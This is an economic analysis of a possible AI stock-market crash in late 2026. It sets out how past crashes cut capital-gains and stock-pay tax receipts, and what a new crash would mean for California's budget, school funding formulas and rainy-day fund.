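If the other sectors lost 0.2 percent, technology's weight in the index is about 35 percent. Neither this estimate nor the 39 percent one includes Alphabet, Amazon or Meta, which the index places in other sectors. At a weight of 39 percent, a halving of technology shares would take almost 20 percent off the index even if nothing else moved. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) noted that more shares in the index rose than fell on 4 December, but the index still had a bad day.

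### The case that prices are reasonable

Today's largest AI companies are very profitable, whereas many internet companies of 1999 had hardly any sales. *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia had strong quarterly results in November even as its share price was collapsing. When a share price falls and profits don't, the price-earnings ratio falls, and some buyers will see a bargain. *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that analysts still expected large gains in the shares. But analysts at banks and brokers rarely advise selling, so their price targets deserve some skepticism.

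AI model developers are also growing fast. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, although its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. The models have improved quickly and now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Each improvement adds to the work that customers might pay for.

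Whether that is enough depends on what the companies are spending. Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, reports a calculation by Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics. A handful of large cloud companies are on course to invest $800 billion this year, twice last year's total, and perhaps $1 trillion or more in 2027. Redwood estimates that yearly AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the spending. Counting from 2026, that means:

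10^(1/4) = 1.78, or growth of 78 percent a year for four years

OpenAI's revenue grew by more than 78 percent in the year to September. But its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter, Xinhua reports. At 78 percent a year, it would have grown about 10 percent in those two months. This could easily be a pause, and one company doesn't represent the whole industry, but revenue growth is the main point on which optimists and pessimists disagree.

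Redwood thinks tenfold growth is possible, though it would mean businesses and jobs changing much faster than they have so far. She expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and shrink by about 10 percent in 2028. She forecasts that the S&P 500 will be 17 percent below its early-October peak by the end of 2027, with "considerably larger falls" in indices that hold more technology shares. Even so, she expects no major downturn, and she expects AI to add about 1 percent a year to American productivity for several years.

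### How a useful technology can still produce a crash

The internet changed almost every business, but the shares of internet companies still crashed. Finlay, quoted in CapRadio's *California's budget projections rely heavily on a continued AI boom* (2026), explains this with Amara's law, the maxim that people overestimate a technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones.

Shareholders can lose money even if they correctly foresee a company's profits but expect them too soon. At a discount rate of 9 percent a year, profits that arrive five years late are worth 1 ÷ 1.09⁵, or 65 percent, as much as if they had arrived on time. The share price should therefore drop by about a third on the day investors notice the delay, even if the technology works exactly as they hoped.

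Investors can also be right about the size of a market and wrong about which companies will win it. If five companies each need 40 percent of the market to justify their share price, together they need sales of twice the market's size, so some of their shareholders must lose. Competition might also push product prices so low that most of the benefit goes to customers. That would be good for the world but would produce very little capital-gains tax.

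Another problem for AI is that its equipment ages quickly. The OECD found that the computing power a dollar buys in leading AI chips has grown 49 percent a year, according to Feng. A company that bought chips two years ago paid about 2.2 times as much for the same computing power as a rival pays today. Cheaper computing helps AI spread, but it also reduces the value of older data centres before they have paid for themselves. Some of their owners have used that equipment as security for loans.

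A share price can take decades to recover from a crash even if the company grows. Cisco made much of the equipment that carried internet traffic, and its share price fell almost 90 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Its yearly sales tripled between 2000 and 2025, but its shares only returned to their 2000 peak in December 2025.

### Why the warnings come early

On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices. The S&P 500 closed that day at 744. It doubled to a peak of 1,527 more than three years later, then fell to a low of 777 in the crash that followed. Even at that low, an investor who had sold on the day of the speech would have missed a small gain.

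California's Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO) called the market overheated in November 2025, when the S&P 500 was around 6,600. In spring 2026 it said only the dot-com boom and the 1920s rivalled the apparent bubble, and it repeated the warning in August. By September some economists thought the bubble was already deflating, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*. Yet on 4 December 2026, after a very bad month, the index was still about 10 percent above its level at the LAO's first warning.

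High prices don't indicate when they will fall. An expensive share can keep rising as long as new buyers arrive, and people who bet against it lose money every month it rises, so many sceptics give up or keep quiet. The LAO's measures pointed to a fall within about two years, so no one could fairly call its warning wrong before late 2027.

### November 2026

Nvidia's shares fell nearly 30 percent from their record on 6 October to $168.89 on 10 November, wiping $1.7 trillion off the company's valuation (Phillips, *Nvidia Shares Just Crashed Nearly 30% in Five Weeks*, 2026). Only about a quarter of that loss, $430 billion, came in the two trading days after a scandal broke over a personal relationship of the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and allegations that restricted chips had reached China. The rest came earlier, when investors were already worried about whether AI spending would pay off,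 a concern also described in *Nvidia Rout Deepens as China Chip Allegations Put Jensen Huang Under Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026).

Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's shares fell another 13 percent that day, according to AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026). Six weeks after the record, the company had lost almost half its valuation, about $2.7 trillion (*2,7 Billionen Dollar futsch*, 2026). Huang owns about 3.6 percent of Nvidia, so he lost roughly $97 billion on paper.

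The board then reinstated Huang. On 23 November the shares rose 31.5 percent, their best day since 2003, and the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of companies on the Nasdaq exchange, rose 6.5 percent, according to Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026). President Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. The shares had lost almost half their value, so they were still about 30 percent below their record. Huang's departure and return explain the largest swings but not the October fall.

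Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on course for their worst November since 2008. On 4 December, after news that OpenAI's revenue was flat, Nvidia lost another 7.8 percent and the S&P 500 closed at 7,297. Redwood's figures imply that the index was already about 6 percent below its peak in early November, and it is now probably about 10 percent below. Nvidia has fallen far enough to count as a crash, but the market as a whole has not.

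Higher interest rates could push prices down further. On 4 December traders put the chance of a quarter-point rise by the Federal Reserve at its 8–9 December meeting at about 95 percent. Rates matter most for companies whose profits lie far in the future. If investors started to demand a 9.5 percent return instead of 9 percent, a company whose payments to its owners grow 4 percent a year would lose 9 percent of its value, while one whose payments grow 6.5 percent a year would lose 17 percent.

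### Three earlier falls

The closing levels of the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq, excluding dividends, show the size of three long falls since 2000. The S&P 500 fell further in the pandemic in early 2020 than it did in 2022, but much more briefly. It lost 34 percent in about five weeks and was back at its old peak by August. The Nasdaq peaked and bottomed on slightly different dates from the S&P 500.

| | S&P 500: fall | S&P 500: peak to low | S&P 500: old peak regained | Nasdaq Composite: fall | Nasdaq Composite: old peak regained |
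|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–02 | 49% | 31 months | May 2007 | 78% | April 2015 |
| 2007–09 | 57% | 17 months | March 2013 | 56% | April 2011 |
| 2022 | 25% | 9 months | January 2024 | 36% | February 2024 |

A repeat of the 2022 fall would take the S&P 500 from 7,297 to about 5,440, and a repeat of the 2000–02 fall would take it to about 3,710. American households own about $65 trillion of shares and funds. If all of it fell in line with the index, they would lose about $16 trillion in the milder case and $32 trillion in the worse one. The richest 1 percent would bear about half of either loss.

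The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) wrote in May that the 2022 fall was mild by historical standards and that the dot-com bust was probably the better parallel. The comparison with 2000 seems right in how prices rose and in the role of a new technology. Today's largest companies are far more profitable than most dot-com companies were, which should keep their prices from falling as far. But the borrowing that worries the OECD has more in common with 2007, when losses on debt spread through the banks.

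Single companies can lose most of their value even when the index falls only mildly. In the 2022 slump, Nvidia's shares fell 66 percent from their peak and Meta's fell 77 percent. Falls like these matter more than the index to a state that taxes the stock pay of a few technology companies.

The dot-com crash was also hard to recognize for a long time. The Nasdaq fell 78 percent, but on the way down it rallied by more than 30 percent three times. Each rally lasted weeks or months and gave investors a reason to think the worst was over.

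## What happened to tax receipts after earlier crashes?

Capital-gains tax revenue fell sharply after each of the last three long declines in American share prices. The S&P 500 lost 49 percent in 2000–02, 57 percent in 2007–09 and 25 percent in 2022, and each time realised gains on federal tax returns fell by more than half.

Those percentages measure the fall from the market's highest day to its lowest. People sell shares all year, so a fairer comparison uses the index's average level for each year. In the table, each entry for gains or tax gives the peak, the low, the percentage fall and the number of years before the total passed its old peak.

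| | After 2000 | After 2007 | After 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, yearly average | −30% by 2002 | −36% by 2009 | −4% in 2022 |
| US realised gains | $644bn to $269bn (−58%); 5 years | $924bn to $263bn (−71%); 11 years | $2,074bn to $943bn (−55%); still below in 2025 |
| US capital-gains tax | $127bn to $49bn (−61%); 7 years | $137bn to $37bn (−73%); 7 years | $336bn to $207bn (−39%); still below in 2025 |
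| US income tax, total | $1,004bn to $794bn (−21%); 6 years | $1,163bn to $899bn (−23%); 6 years | $2,632bn to $2,176bn (−17%); 3 years |
| California realised gains | $118bn to $36bn (−70%); 6 years | $132bn to $29bn (−78%); 10 years | $349bn to $131bn (−62%); still below in 2025 |
| California tax on gains | $10.6bn to $3.2bn (−70%); 7 years | $10.9bn to $2.3bn (−79%); 7 years | about $35bn to $13bn (−62%); still below in 2025 |
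| California income tax, total | $45bn to $33bn (−26%); 5 years | $54bn to $43bn (−20%); about 5 years | $137bn to $102bn (−26%); 4 years |

The U.S. Treasury's *Taxes Paid on Capital Gains for Returns with Positive Net Capital Gains* (2016) provides the federal figures for gains through 2014, and the Tax Foundation's *Federal Taxes on Capital Gains for Returns with Positive Net Capital Gains* extends them to 2025. California's gains come from state budget documents, and its tax on gains after 2021 is estimated at 10% of those gains. Total income tax is by fiscal year, so it reaches its low somewhat later than gains do.

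### The internet crash

California's income tax receipts grew from $16.3 billion in 1994-95 to $44.8 billion in 2000-01. In November 2001, with the Nasdaq already far below its peak, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2001) forecast that they would fall to $36.7 billion in 2001-02 and partly recover to $41.7 billion the year after. That would have been by far the steepest fall in three decades. Receipts fell further than forecast, to about $33 billion, and did not rebound in 2002-03.

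Almost all of the fall in California's income tax revenue came from capital gains and employee stock options. Tax on these went from just under $17 billion in 2000 to $4.6 billion, a loss of $12.4 billion, according to Reason's *Taxing Problem* (2003). Total income tax fell by about $12 billion, so tax on Californians' other income barely changed.

The federal government lost more dollars but had other sources of revenue. Capital-gains tax made up about 13 percent of federal income tax revenue in 2000. The normal share at the time was 4 to 7 percent, according to a CBO brief. Capital-gains tax revenue had fallen $78 billion by 2002, and total income tax revenue fell $211 billion between fiscal 2000 and 2003. The 2001 recession and the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 account for much of the difference.

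Realised gains passed their 2000 level in 2005, but the tax on them took until 2007, because in May 2003 Congress cut the top rate on long-term gains from 20 to 15 percent. At the average rate that people paid in 2000, the gains of 2005 would have produced about $137 billion, above the old peak. (The lower rate may have encouraged some of the sales, so the true delay from the tax cut was probably a bit less than two years.)

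### The financial crisis

The fall after 2007 was the deepest of the three, and the recovery was the slowest. Americans' realised gains did not return to their 2007 level until 2018. Federal capital-gains tax receipts returned to their peak in 2014, but only because Congress had raised the top rate to 23.8 percent in 2013. California's receipts from taxing gains also returned to their peak in 2014, after voters approved higher rates on top incomes in 2012. Without those higher rates, the state's receipts would not have recovered until about 2017.

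Capital gains provided 11.4 percent of California's General Fund tax revenue in 2007-08 and 2.7 percent two years later. Total General Fund revenue did not exceed its 2007-08 level of $102.6 billion until 2013-14, according to the State of California, and that was also with help from the new tax rates.

Even in early December 2009, when officials had already seen eleven months of share prices, California overestimated that year's capital gains by almost 50 percent. The state expected Californians to realise $42.4 billion of gains, but the later figure was $28.8 billion.

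Total federal revenue fell to 14.6 percent of economic output in 2009 and 2010, the lowest in half a century, according to CBO (2016). It had been 20 percent in 2000.

### The fall of 2022

Share prices fell much less in 2022, and the average level of the S&P 500 in 2023 was about the same as in 2021. Yet realised gains dropped 38 percent in 2022 and another 27 percent in 2023.

The height of the peak explains much of this. Realised gains in 2021 equalled 8.75 percent of US economic output, compared with about 6.3 percent in 2000 and 6.4 percent in 2007. In California they fell from a record 11.6 percent of personal income in 2021 to 5.2 percent in 2022, according to the Pacific Research Institute's *California's flawed budgeting causes routine deficits*. Between September 2020 and September 2021, the state's tax collections had grown at an annual rate of 30 percent, the fastest in at least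 four decades.

California's income tax collections then fell 25 percent in a year. CalChamber's *California Revenue Shortfall Tagged at $58 Billion, May Worsen Next Year* reported that the legislature's budget advisers called this similar to the declines of the Great Recession and the dot-com bust. The tax authorities had postponed the 2023 filing deadline for most Californians, so the state adopted its next budget before it knew the size of the shortfall. Income tax revenue for fiscal years 2022-23 and 2023-24 combined was $65 billion below what the June 2022 budget had assumed, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

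Federal forecasters also underestimated the drop. In March 2023, almost halfway through the fiscal year, the White House (2023) expected total receipts to fall 1.9 percent, to $4.80 trillion, as capital gains returned to normal. Receipts fell 9 percent, to about $4.44 trillion. Postponed tax deadlines pushed roughly $35 billion into the following year, which explains only a tenth of the shortfall.

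From 2015 on, the Tax Foundation uses estimates of federal capital gains tax by fiscal year but lists the gains by calendar year, so most of the $336 billion in tax listed for 2022 was on sales made in 2021. Dividing that tax by 2022 gains gives an average rate of 26 percent, which is above the top rate on long-term gains, while dividing it by 2021 gains gives a more believable 16 percent.

With help from the AI boom, total income tax recovered fairly quickly, by fiscal 2025 for the federal government and by 2025-26 for California. Realised gains, however, were still 30 percent below their 2021 peak nationally in 2025 and 18 percent below it in California, although the S&P 500 was more than 40 percent higher. In May 2026 the State of California forecast that gains in the state would be $250 billion in 2026 and $247 billion in 2027, both well below the 2021 record of $349 billion.

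### How a 20 percent fall can halve a gain

A share's cost basis doesn't change when its price falls, so the gain shrinks by a larger percentage than the price. If someone bought a share at $60 and it now trades at $100, the gain is $40. A 20 percent fall in the price, to $80, cuts the gain in half, to $20.

The general rule, for any holding that is still in profit, is:

fall in the gain = fall in the price ÷ the part of the price that was gain

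If a seller's gain is 40 percent of the share price, a 20 percent fall in the price cuts the gain by half (20% ÷ 40% = 50%). The smaller the gain is as a share of the price, the more the same fall reduces it in percentage terms.

| Price paid | Gain at $100 | Gain at $80 | Gain at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $80 | $60 |
| $30 | $70 | $50 | $30 |
| $60 | $40 | $20 | $0 |
| $90 | $10 | −$10 | −$30 |
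| All four | $220 | $140 | $60 |

A 40 percent fall in the price cuts the combined gain by 73 percent. That is close to what happened in 2007–09, when the average level of the index fell 36 percent and federal gains fell 71 percent, though the four holdings are invented and the match is partly luck. The tax authority can't simply add up the last row, because one person's loss doesn't cancel another person's gain. If four unrelated people own the shares, their taxable gains at a price of $60 total $90, a fall of 59 percent, and the fourth person has a $30 loss to use elsewhere. If one investor bought all four shares at different times, the loss offsets the gains and the taxable gain is $60.

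Gains also rise by a larger percentage than prices in a boom, which is why tax receipts surge. When the price climbs from $60 to $100, a rise of two-thirds, the combined gain of the four more than triples, from $60 to $220.

This arithmetic can't explain 2022, however. The average share price was only 4 percent lower than in 2021, and no plausible mix of cost bases could produce a 38 percent fall in gains from that. People must have sold much less, or sold different assets.

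### Owners who wait

Owners can fairly easily move a sale from one year to another, and tax changes provide the clearest evidence. The top US tax rate on long-term capital gains rose from 20 to 28 percent at the start of 1987. People rushed to sell before the deadline, so realised gains rose from $172 billion in 1985 to $328 billion in 1986, then fell to $148 billion in 1987. The tax paid on them dropped from $53 billion to $34 billion despite the higher rate. The stock market crashed in October 1987, but most of the fall in gains surely came from the rush the year before.

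Taxpayers also took gains early ahead of the federal tax increase of 2013. California's forecasters assumed that taxpayers had moved a fifth of their 2013 gains into 2012, and the state's realised gains fell from $100 billion in 2012 to $80 billion in 2013, even though share prices rose sharply.

A crash gives owners a different reason to wait, because they hope the price will recover. Owners who don't need the cash lose nothing in tax by holding on. Owners whose shares are worth less than they paid have a reason to sell, because they can set the loss against other gains. Sellers in a bad year therefore include more people with losses and fewer with large profits, and the average taxable gain per sale falls by more than the drop in prices alone would cause.

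### Losses that last for years

Losses cancel a large share of capital gains even in good years. In 2006, Californians had $143 billion of gross gains and $43 billion of gross losses, according to *The California Capital Asset Sample* (Chamberlain, 2008). In 2000, their gross gains were $165 billion, about $113 billion of it from shares, according to the California Franchise Tax Board's *Capital Gains, Now You See Them*. That was the last year of the boom, and the Nasdaq had already started to fall. The state's figure after losses was $118 billion, so losses cancelled roughly $50 billion.

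Investors can use losses from a crash to offset taxable gains in later years. They can also deduct up to $3,000 of losses a year from wages and other income, a limit Congress has not raised since 1978. The limit protects tax revenue in the year of the crash but leaves investors with more unused losses to carry forward.

Suppose an investor loses $50,000 in 2002 and has no gains that year. The market recovers, and the investor realises $10,000 of gains every year from 2003.

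- In 2002, $3,000 of the loss comes off the investor's wages and $47,000 carries forward.
- In each year from 2003 to 2005, the loss cancels the $10,000 gain and another $3,000 of wages. By the end of 2005, $8,000 is left.
- In 2006 the last $8,000 cancels most of that year's gain, and the investor pays tax on $2,000.

The investor makes $30,000 over three years of recovery before the government collects any capital-gains tax from them. An investor with bigger losses or smaller gains goes longer without owing the tax.

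The effect on the country as a whole is harder to estimate. One approach is to compare years with similar share prices before and after a crash.

| Years compared | Average S&P 500 | US realised gains | Gains as a share of economic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 and 2004 | 1,086 and 1,131 | $455bn and $499bn | 5.0% and 4.1% |
| 2005 and 2011 | 1,207 and 1,268 | $690bn and $404bn | 5.3% and 2.6% |
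| 2007 and 2014 | 1,477 and 1,931 | $924bn and $716bn | 6.4% and 4.0% |

Two years after the internet crash ended, capital gains were about a fifth smaller, relative to the economy, than they had been at the same share prices during the boom. The shortfall after the financial crisis was much larger. In 2014, five years after the market's low, gains were still 23 percent below their 2007 level, even though the share index was 31 percent higher than in 2007.

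Unused losses can't be the only reason. People who bought near the top had little gain to report when prices recovered. Property, which also produces capital gains, recovered slowly after 2009. The higher federal capital gains rate from 2013 gave owners a reason to delay selling. The Treasury's totals don't separate these causes, so five years is better read as how long the combined effects of a severe crash can last than as how long the losses themselves last.

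The most extreme case is the 1930s. In FRED's *Tax-return measures*, a long series on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data site, gains on 1929 tax returns exceeded losses by $745 million. Losses then exceeded gains in every year from 1930 to 1934, and again in 1940. The tax rules on losses were different then, and the Depression is not a forecast, but it shows that a tax base measured as gains minus losses can stay below zero for years.

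### Pay in shares

Stock-based pay fell even faster than capital gains in the internet crash. California's tax revenue from options appears to have fallen by three-quarters, from about $6 billion in 2000 to perhaps $1.5 billion in 2002. These figures are rough because they come from subtracting the state's estimate of its capital-gains tax from Reason's combined figure for options and capital gains.

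Options behave like shares with a high cost basis. An employee with the right to buy at $60 has $40 of taxable pay per share when the price is $100, $20 when it is $80, and none at $60 or below, because nobody exercises an option to buy shares for more than the market price. In 2001, many technology workers held options that had become worthless.

Restricted stock units, which now make up most technology stock pay, have no purchase price, so their taxable value falls only as fast as the share price. Employees also can't postpone the income, because the units vest on a schedule they don't control. Companies that set new awards in dollars hand out more shares after the price falls, so part of the lost pay returns over the next few years.

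### A falling market without a recession

The 2008 crash came with a severe recession, so it is hard to tell how much tax revenue was lost to each. Since then, California has twice had one without the other.

In January 2020 the State of California modelled a moderate recession combined with a 45 percent fall in the stock market. It estimated that it would lose close to $50 billion in revenue over two years and $15 billion to $20 billion a year for some time after. A recession began within weeks. Nearly 3 million Californians lost their jobs and unemployment peaked at 16 percent, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *From Pandemic to AI Boom* (2026). The state wrote its budget to close a $54 billion gap.

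But share prices recovered by August, and the expected revenue loss did not happen. By November the three largest taxes had brought in $11 billion, or 22 percent, more than budgeted. The state collects most of its income tax from high earners, and employment among people earning more than $60 an hour was already back to normal. Most of the lost jobs paid under $20 an hour. Very large federal aid also held up incomes, so 2020 doesn't clearly show how an ordinary recession affects revenue.

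In 2022, shares fell, but the country kept adding jobs and unemployment stayed below 4 percent. California's income tax revenue still dropped by a quarter, more than in 2008-09.

The stock market seems to matter more than a recession for how far California's income tax receipts fall. A recession reduces revenue from other sources too, and makes the losses last. By early 2011 the state was collecting about $32 billion a year less from income and sales taxes than it had projected before the crisis. Only a quarter of that, about $8 billion, was tax on capital gains. The rest was about $11 billion of sales tax, $6 billion of tax on wages and $7 billion of tax on other income. Wages and consumer spending did not fall comparably after 2022, and the recovery was quicker.

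The federal evidence is less clear. Capital-gains tax fell by about $129 billion between fiscal 2022 and 2023, only 28 percent of the fall in total income tax and a smaller share than in the two earlier episodes. Business income and stock-based pay, which also follow the market, explain part of the rest. The end of a pandemic boom in incomes that had little to do with shares explains another part.

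### How an AI crash could differ

Founders of AI companies have a low basis, as in the first row of the table of four shareholders, so they would still owe tax on any shares they sold after a crash. That would support tax receipts only if they kept selling through the crash or lenders forced them to sell. Founders rarely sell, and the four richest Californians realised 1.6 percent of their gains in seven years.

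Many ordinary investors also have large gains after such a long rise in prices. The effect on them of a 20 percent fall in the S&P 500 from its 4 December 2026 level would depend on when they bought.

| Bought the index at | Gain per unit at 7,297 | After a 20% fall, to 5,838 | Change in the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,061 (average for 2015) | 5,236 | 3,777 | −28% |
| 3,840 (end of 2022) | 3,457 | 1,998 | −42% |
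| 6,846 (end of 2025) | 451 | −1,008 | Gain becomes a loss |

Low cost bases are not as new as they sound, though. An investor who bought the index in 1990 had paid less than a quarter of its 2000 price, yet realised gains still fell 58 percent over the next two years.

The people who sell most readily would be less likely to have taxable gains after a crash. Employees whose shares vested at 2026 prices would have losses. Investors paid about $170 billion for newly issued shares in SpaceX and Anthropic this year, so those shares have a 2026 cost basis. If the shares fall, their owners can sell at a loss and carry any unused losses forward into the recovery.

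Receipts from capital gains have less far to fall than in 2021. Americans realised gains worth about 4.75 percent of economic output in 2025. A return to the 2002 level of about 2.5 percent would cut those gains by roughly half, and a return to the 2009 level of 1.8 percent by more than 60 percent. The same is not true of receipts from stock pay, which has kept growing with the boom. A fall in the share price would reduce the tax withheld on stock pay from the next vesting date.

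## What would a crash do to California's budget, and could its reserves cover it?

California plans to spend about $250 billion from its General Fund in the fiscal year from July 2026 to June 2027. About half goes to schools, community colleges and public universities, and another third to health and social services, mainly Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people with low incomes (Legislative Analyst's Office, *Proposition 2*, 2026). Roughly a sixth of the money comes from tax on realised gains and on stock pay at ten technology companies.

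California can't borrow to cover a budget shortfall after a crash as the federal government can, because its constitution requires the legislature to pass a balanced budget every year. When revenue falls short, lawmakers have to use reserves, cut spending, raise taxes or push costs into later years.

### Why the budget depends on so few people

Income tax provides about three-fifths of General Fund revenue. Its rates climb from 1 percent on the first dollars of income to 13.3 percent on income above $1 million. A single person with $100,000 in wages owes about $5,300. Someone with 100 times that income, $10 million, owes about $1.3 million, nearly 250 times as much tax. If a crash halves the higher earner's income, the state loses about $665,000, as much as it collects from 125 people earning $100,000.

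The top 1 percent of taxpayers by income, somewhat under 200,000 returns, usually pay between 40 and 50 percent of the state's income tax. Their share rises in booms and was close to half in 2021. Their income tax provides more than a quarter of the General Fund, and much of their income comes from shares.

California taxes realised gains at the same rates as wages, so it collects more in a boom and loses more in a crash than it would if it taxed gains at a lower rate. Its other taxes do little to steady its total revenue. The sales tax covers mainly physical goods and grows more slowly than the economy, and property tax, one of the steadiest taxes, goes to local governments.

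A fall in the whole market would hurt the budget much more than a fall in one company's shares. After Nvidia's shares plunged in November, Chris Hoene of the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group that favours more public spending, said he expected no immediate effect on the budget, since the company's own taxes depend on its chip sales. Jesse Gabriel, who chairs the budget committee in the lower house of the legislature, also expected a modest cost, according to Focal News' *California Budget Analyst Warns Stock Market Crash Could Balloon State Deficit* (2026). Hoene did not count the tax on employees' stock pay, but his conclusion holds up. If a fifth of the $14 billion a year that the state collects on stock pay came from Nvidia, a 30 percent fall in its share price would cost about $840 million a year, less than Anthropic's listing brought in during one month.

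### Two official estimates

In November the Legislative Analyst's Office published two budget scenarios for the next four years. In its main forecast, the state ends the 2027-28 fiscal year $2 billion short, and annual deficits exceed $15 billion from 2028-29. In the second scenario, share prices peak at the end of 2026 and crash during 2027, and annual deficits exceed $30 billion. Yu puts the 2028-29 deficit in this scenario at $35 billion. Revenue in the crash scenario is more than $130 billion below the main forecast over the period, according to EconoTimes' *California’s Revenue Boom Fails to Resolve Long-Term Budget Imbalance* (2026).

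The $2 billion is what remains at the end of the year after counting money left over from earlier years, while the $15 billion is the difference between one year's revenue and that year's spending. The state can therefore pass a balanced budget while spending more than it collects, as long as it has enough leftover money to cover the difference.

The main forecast already allows for some risk of a crash. The LAO deliberately set it lower than recent tax collections suggest, and it assumes the increase in income tax revenue will reverse from 2027-28. If the boom continued, the deficits would be smaller than $15 billion. Compared with that outcome, a crash would cost more than $130 billion.

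In May, the Department of Finance, the governor's budget office, gave a much smaller estimate. It said revenue could be $15 billion to $20 billion below its forecast, even without a recession, if share prices fell more than 20 percent during 2026 and stayed down to the end of the year. A recession would make the loss larger.

| Estimate | Fall in share prices | What it counts | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
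| Department of Finance, May 2026 | Over 20%, no recession | Revenue below forecast | To June 2027 | $15–20 billion |
| LAO, May 2026 | As in 2022 | Income tax below budget | Two fiscal years | $65 billion |
| LAO, May 2026 | As in 2000–02 | Revenue lost | Not stated | $100 billion |
| LAO, November 2026 | Crash during 2027 | Revenue below main forecast | About four years | Over $130 billion |
| LAO, November 2026 | Crash during 2027 | Yearly deficit | Each year | Over $30 billion |

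The $65 billion is the actual shortfall after the 2022 slump, and the $100 billion comes from the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026).

The two estimates differ mostly because they cover different periods. The department counted losses only up to June 2027. Taxpayers who sold shares in 2026 settle their bills by April 2027, so its estimate covers one bad year of gains, while the LAO's covers several. The department also counted only lost revenue, while the LAO's deficits include the gap that would exist even without a crash.

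The department's figure looks reasonable within its narrow limits. In 2022 Californians' realised gains fell by more than half as a share of their income. A similar fall from 2025's $287 billion would leave gains of about $129 billion, $121 billion less than the department expected for 2026. At 10 cents of tax per dollar of gains, the state would lose $12 billion. A 20 percent fall in stock pay at the technology companies would cost it almost $3 billion more over a year, and the business income of fund managers and others would fall too.

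But little time remains for the department's scenario to occur. On 4 December the S&P 500 was only about 10 percent below its peak. If the crash comes in 2027, as in the LAO's version, the state will already have collected most of the tax on 2026 gains, and the worst losses will fall after the period the department's estimate covers. The estimate of $15 billion to $20 billion is therefore a poor guide to what the next governor, Xavier Becerra, would face. He presents his first budget in January.

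### Where a lost dollar goes

Proposition 98, a 1988 amendment to the state constitution, guarantees schools and community colleges a minimum amount of money each year. Their share is generally about 40 percent of the General Fund, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Betting on the bubble*. In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office put the guarantee at $117.8 billion for 2026-27. The amount the state owes usually rises and falls with its revenue.

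The constitution also requires the state to put some revenue into reserves and extra debt payments. Between them, these rules commit about 50 cents of each additional dollar, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. Suppose General Fund revenue comes in $10 billion lower than expected:

- The schools' guarantee falls by about $4 billion.
- Required reserve deposits and debt payments fall by perhaps $1 billion.
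- Medi-Cal, prisons, universities and everything else have to absorb the other $5 billion.

Because of these rules, a $130 billion loss of revenue would leave the state with deficits of $30 billion to $35 billion a year. Spread evenly over four years, the loss is about $33 billion a year. The formulas offset half of that, leaving about $16 billion, and the $15 billion deficit in the main forecast brings the total to $31 billion.

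The formulas also offset much of the revenue gain in a boom. The LAO's forecast in May was $25 billion higher than the governor's January estimate, but the office expected the budget to improve by only about $12 billion. In November 2025, revenue was $11 billion higher than budgeted, but requirements for schools, reserves and debt absorbed almost all of it, according to *LAO Publication*, a summary for California's counties.

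The budget can therefore look only half as exposed as it is, because the other half of the loss falls mainly on schools. In the crash scenario, schools and colleges would receive about $52 billion less over four years than in the main forecast. Their separate reserve would hold about $10 billion under the governor's May plan.

The formulas also help less if the state learns late that revenue has fallen short. Because tax deadlines were postponed in 2023, lawmakers overestimated revenue, and the state gave schools and colleges $6.2 billion more than the guarantee for 2022-23 required. Lawmakers let them keep the money and spread the cost over later budgets, at $500 million a year for twelve years from 2027-28 and a smaller amount in 2039-40, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *Should Voters Approve Proposition 2?*.

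The governor's May plan tried to avoid a repeat by giving schools $4 billion less than the estimated guarantee for 2025-26. The state would pay the rest later if revenue holds up, but may owe nothing more if revenue falls. The LAO saw merit in the caution but counted the $4 billion as borrowing and wanted the state to set the money aside.

### How the rainy-day fund fills

The state's main reserve is the Budget Stabilization Account, usually called the rainy-day fund. Each year the state sets aside 1.5 percent of General Fund revenue, half for the fund and half for debts such as staff pensions. When tax on capital gains exceeds 8 percent of General Fund tax revenue, the state also takes the excess, subtracts the schools' share, and splits the rest equally between the fund and debt payments.

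In November 2026 voters approved changes to these rules in Proposition 2, as CalMatters' *Californians vote to grow the state’s savings amid AI-driven economic boom* (2026) reported. The state must keep making deposits until the fund reaches 20 percent of General Fund taxes, instead of 10 percent. Any gains tax above 10 percent of revenue also counts one and a half times in the calculation. The new deposit rules start in the 2027-28 fiscal year, according to the text published by the California Secretary of State.

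Suppose the state collects $250 billion, of which $30 billion, or 12 percent, is tax on capital gains. The 8 percent line is then $20 billion and the 10 percent line is $25 billion.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gains tax between the two lines | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Gains tax above the 10 percent line | $5 billion | $7.5 billion (1.5 × $5 billion) |
| Schools' share, at 40 percent | −$4 billion | −$5 billion |
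| Half of the remainder, into the fund | $3 billion | $3.75 billion |
| Half of the yearly 1.5 percent | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Total deposit | $4.9 billion | $5.6 billion |

The new rule adds about $750 million in a very good year. The California Budget & Policy Center found that it would have increased the amount set aside in only six of the fourteen years from 2010-11 to 2023-24, and by no more than 1 or 2 percent of revenue each time.

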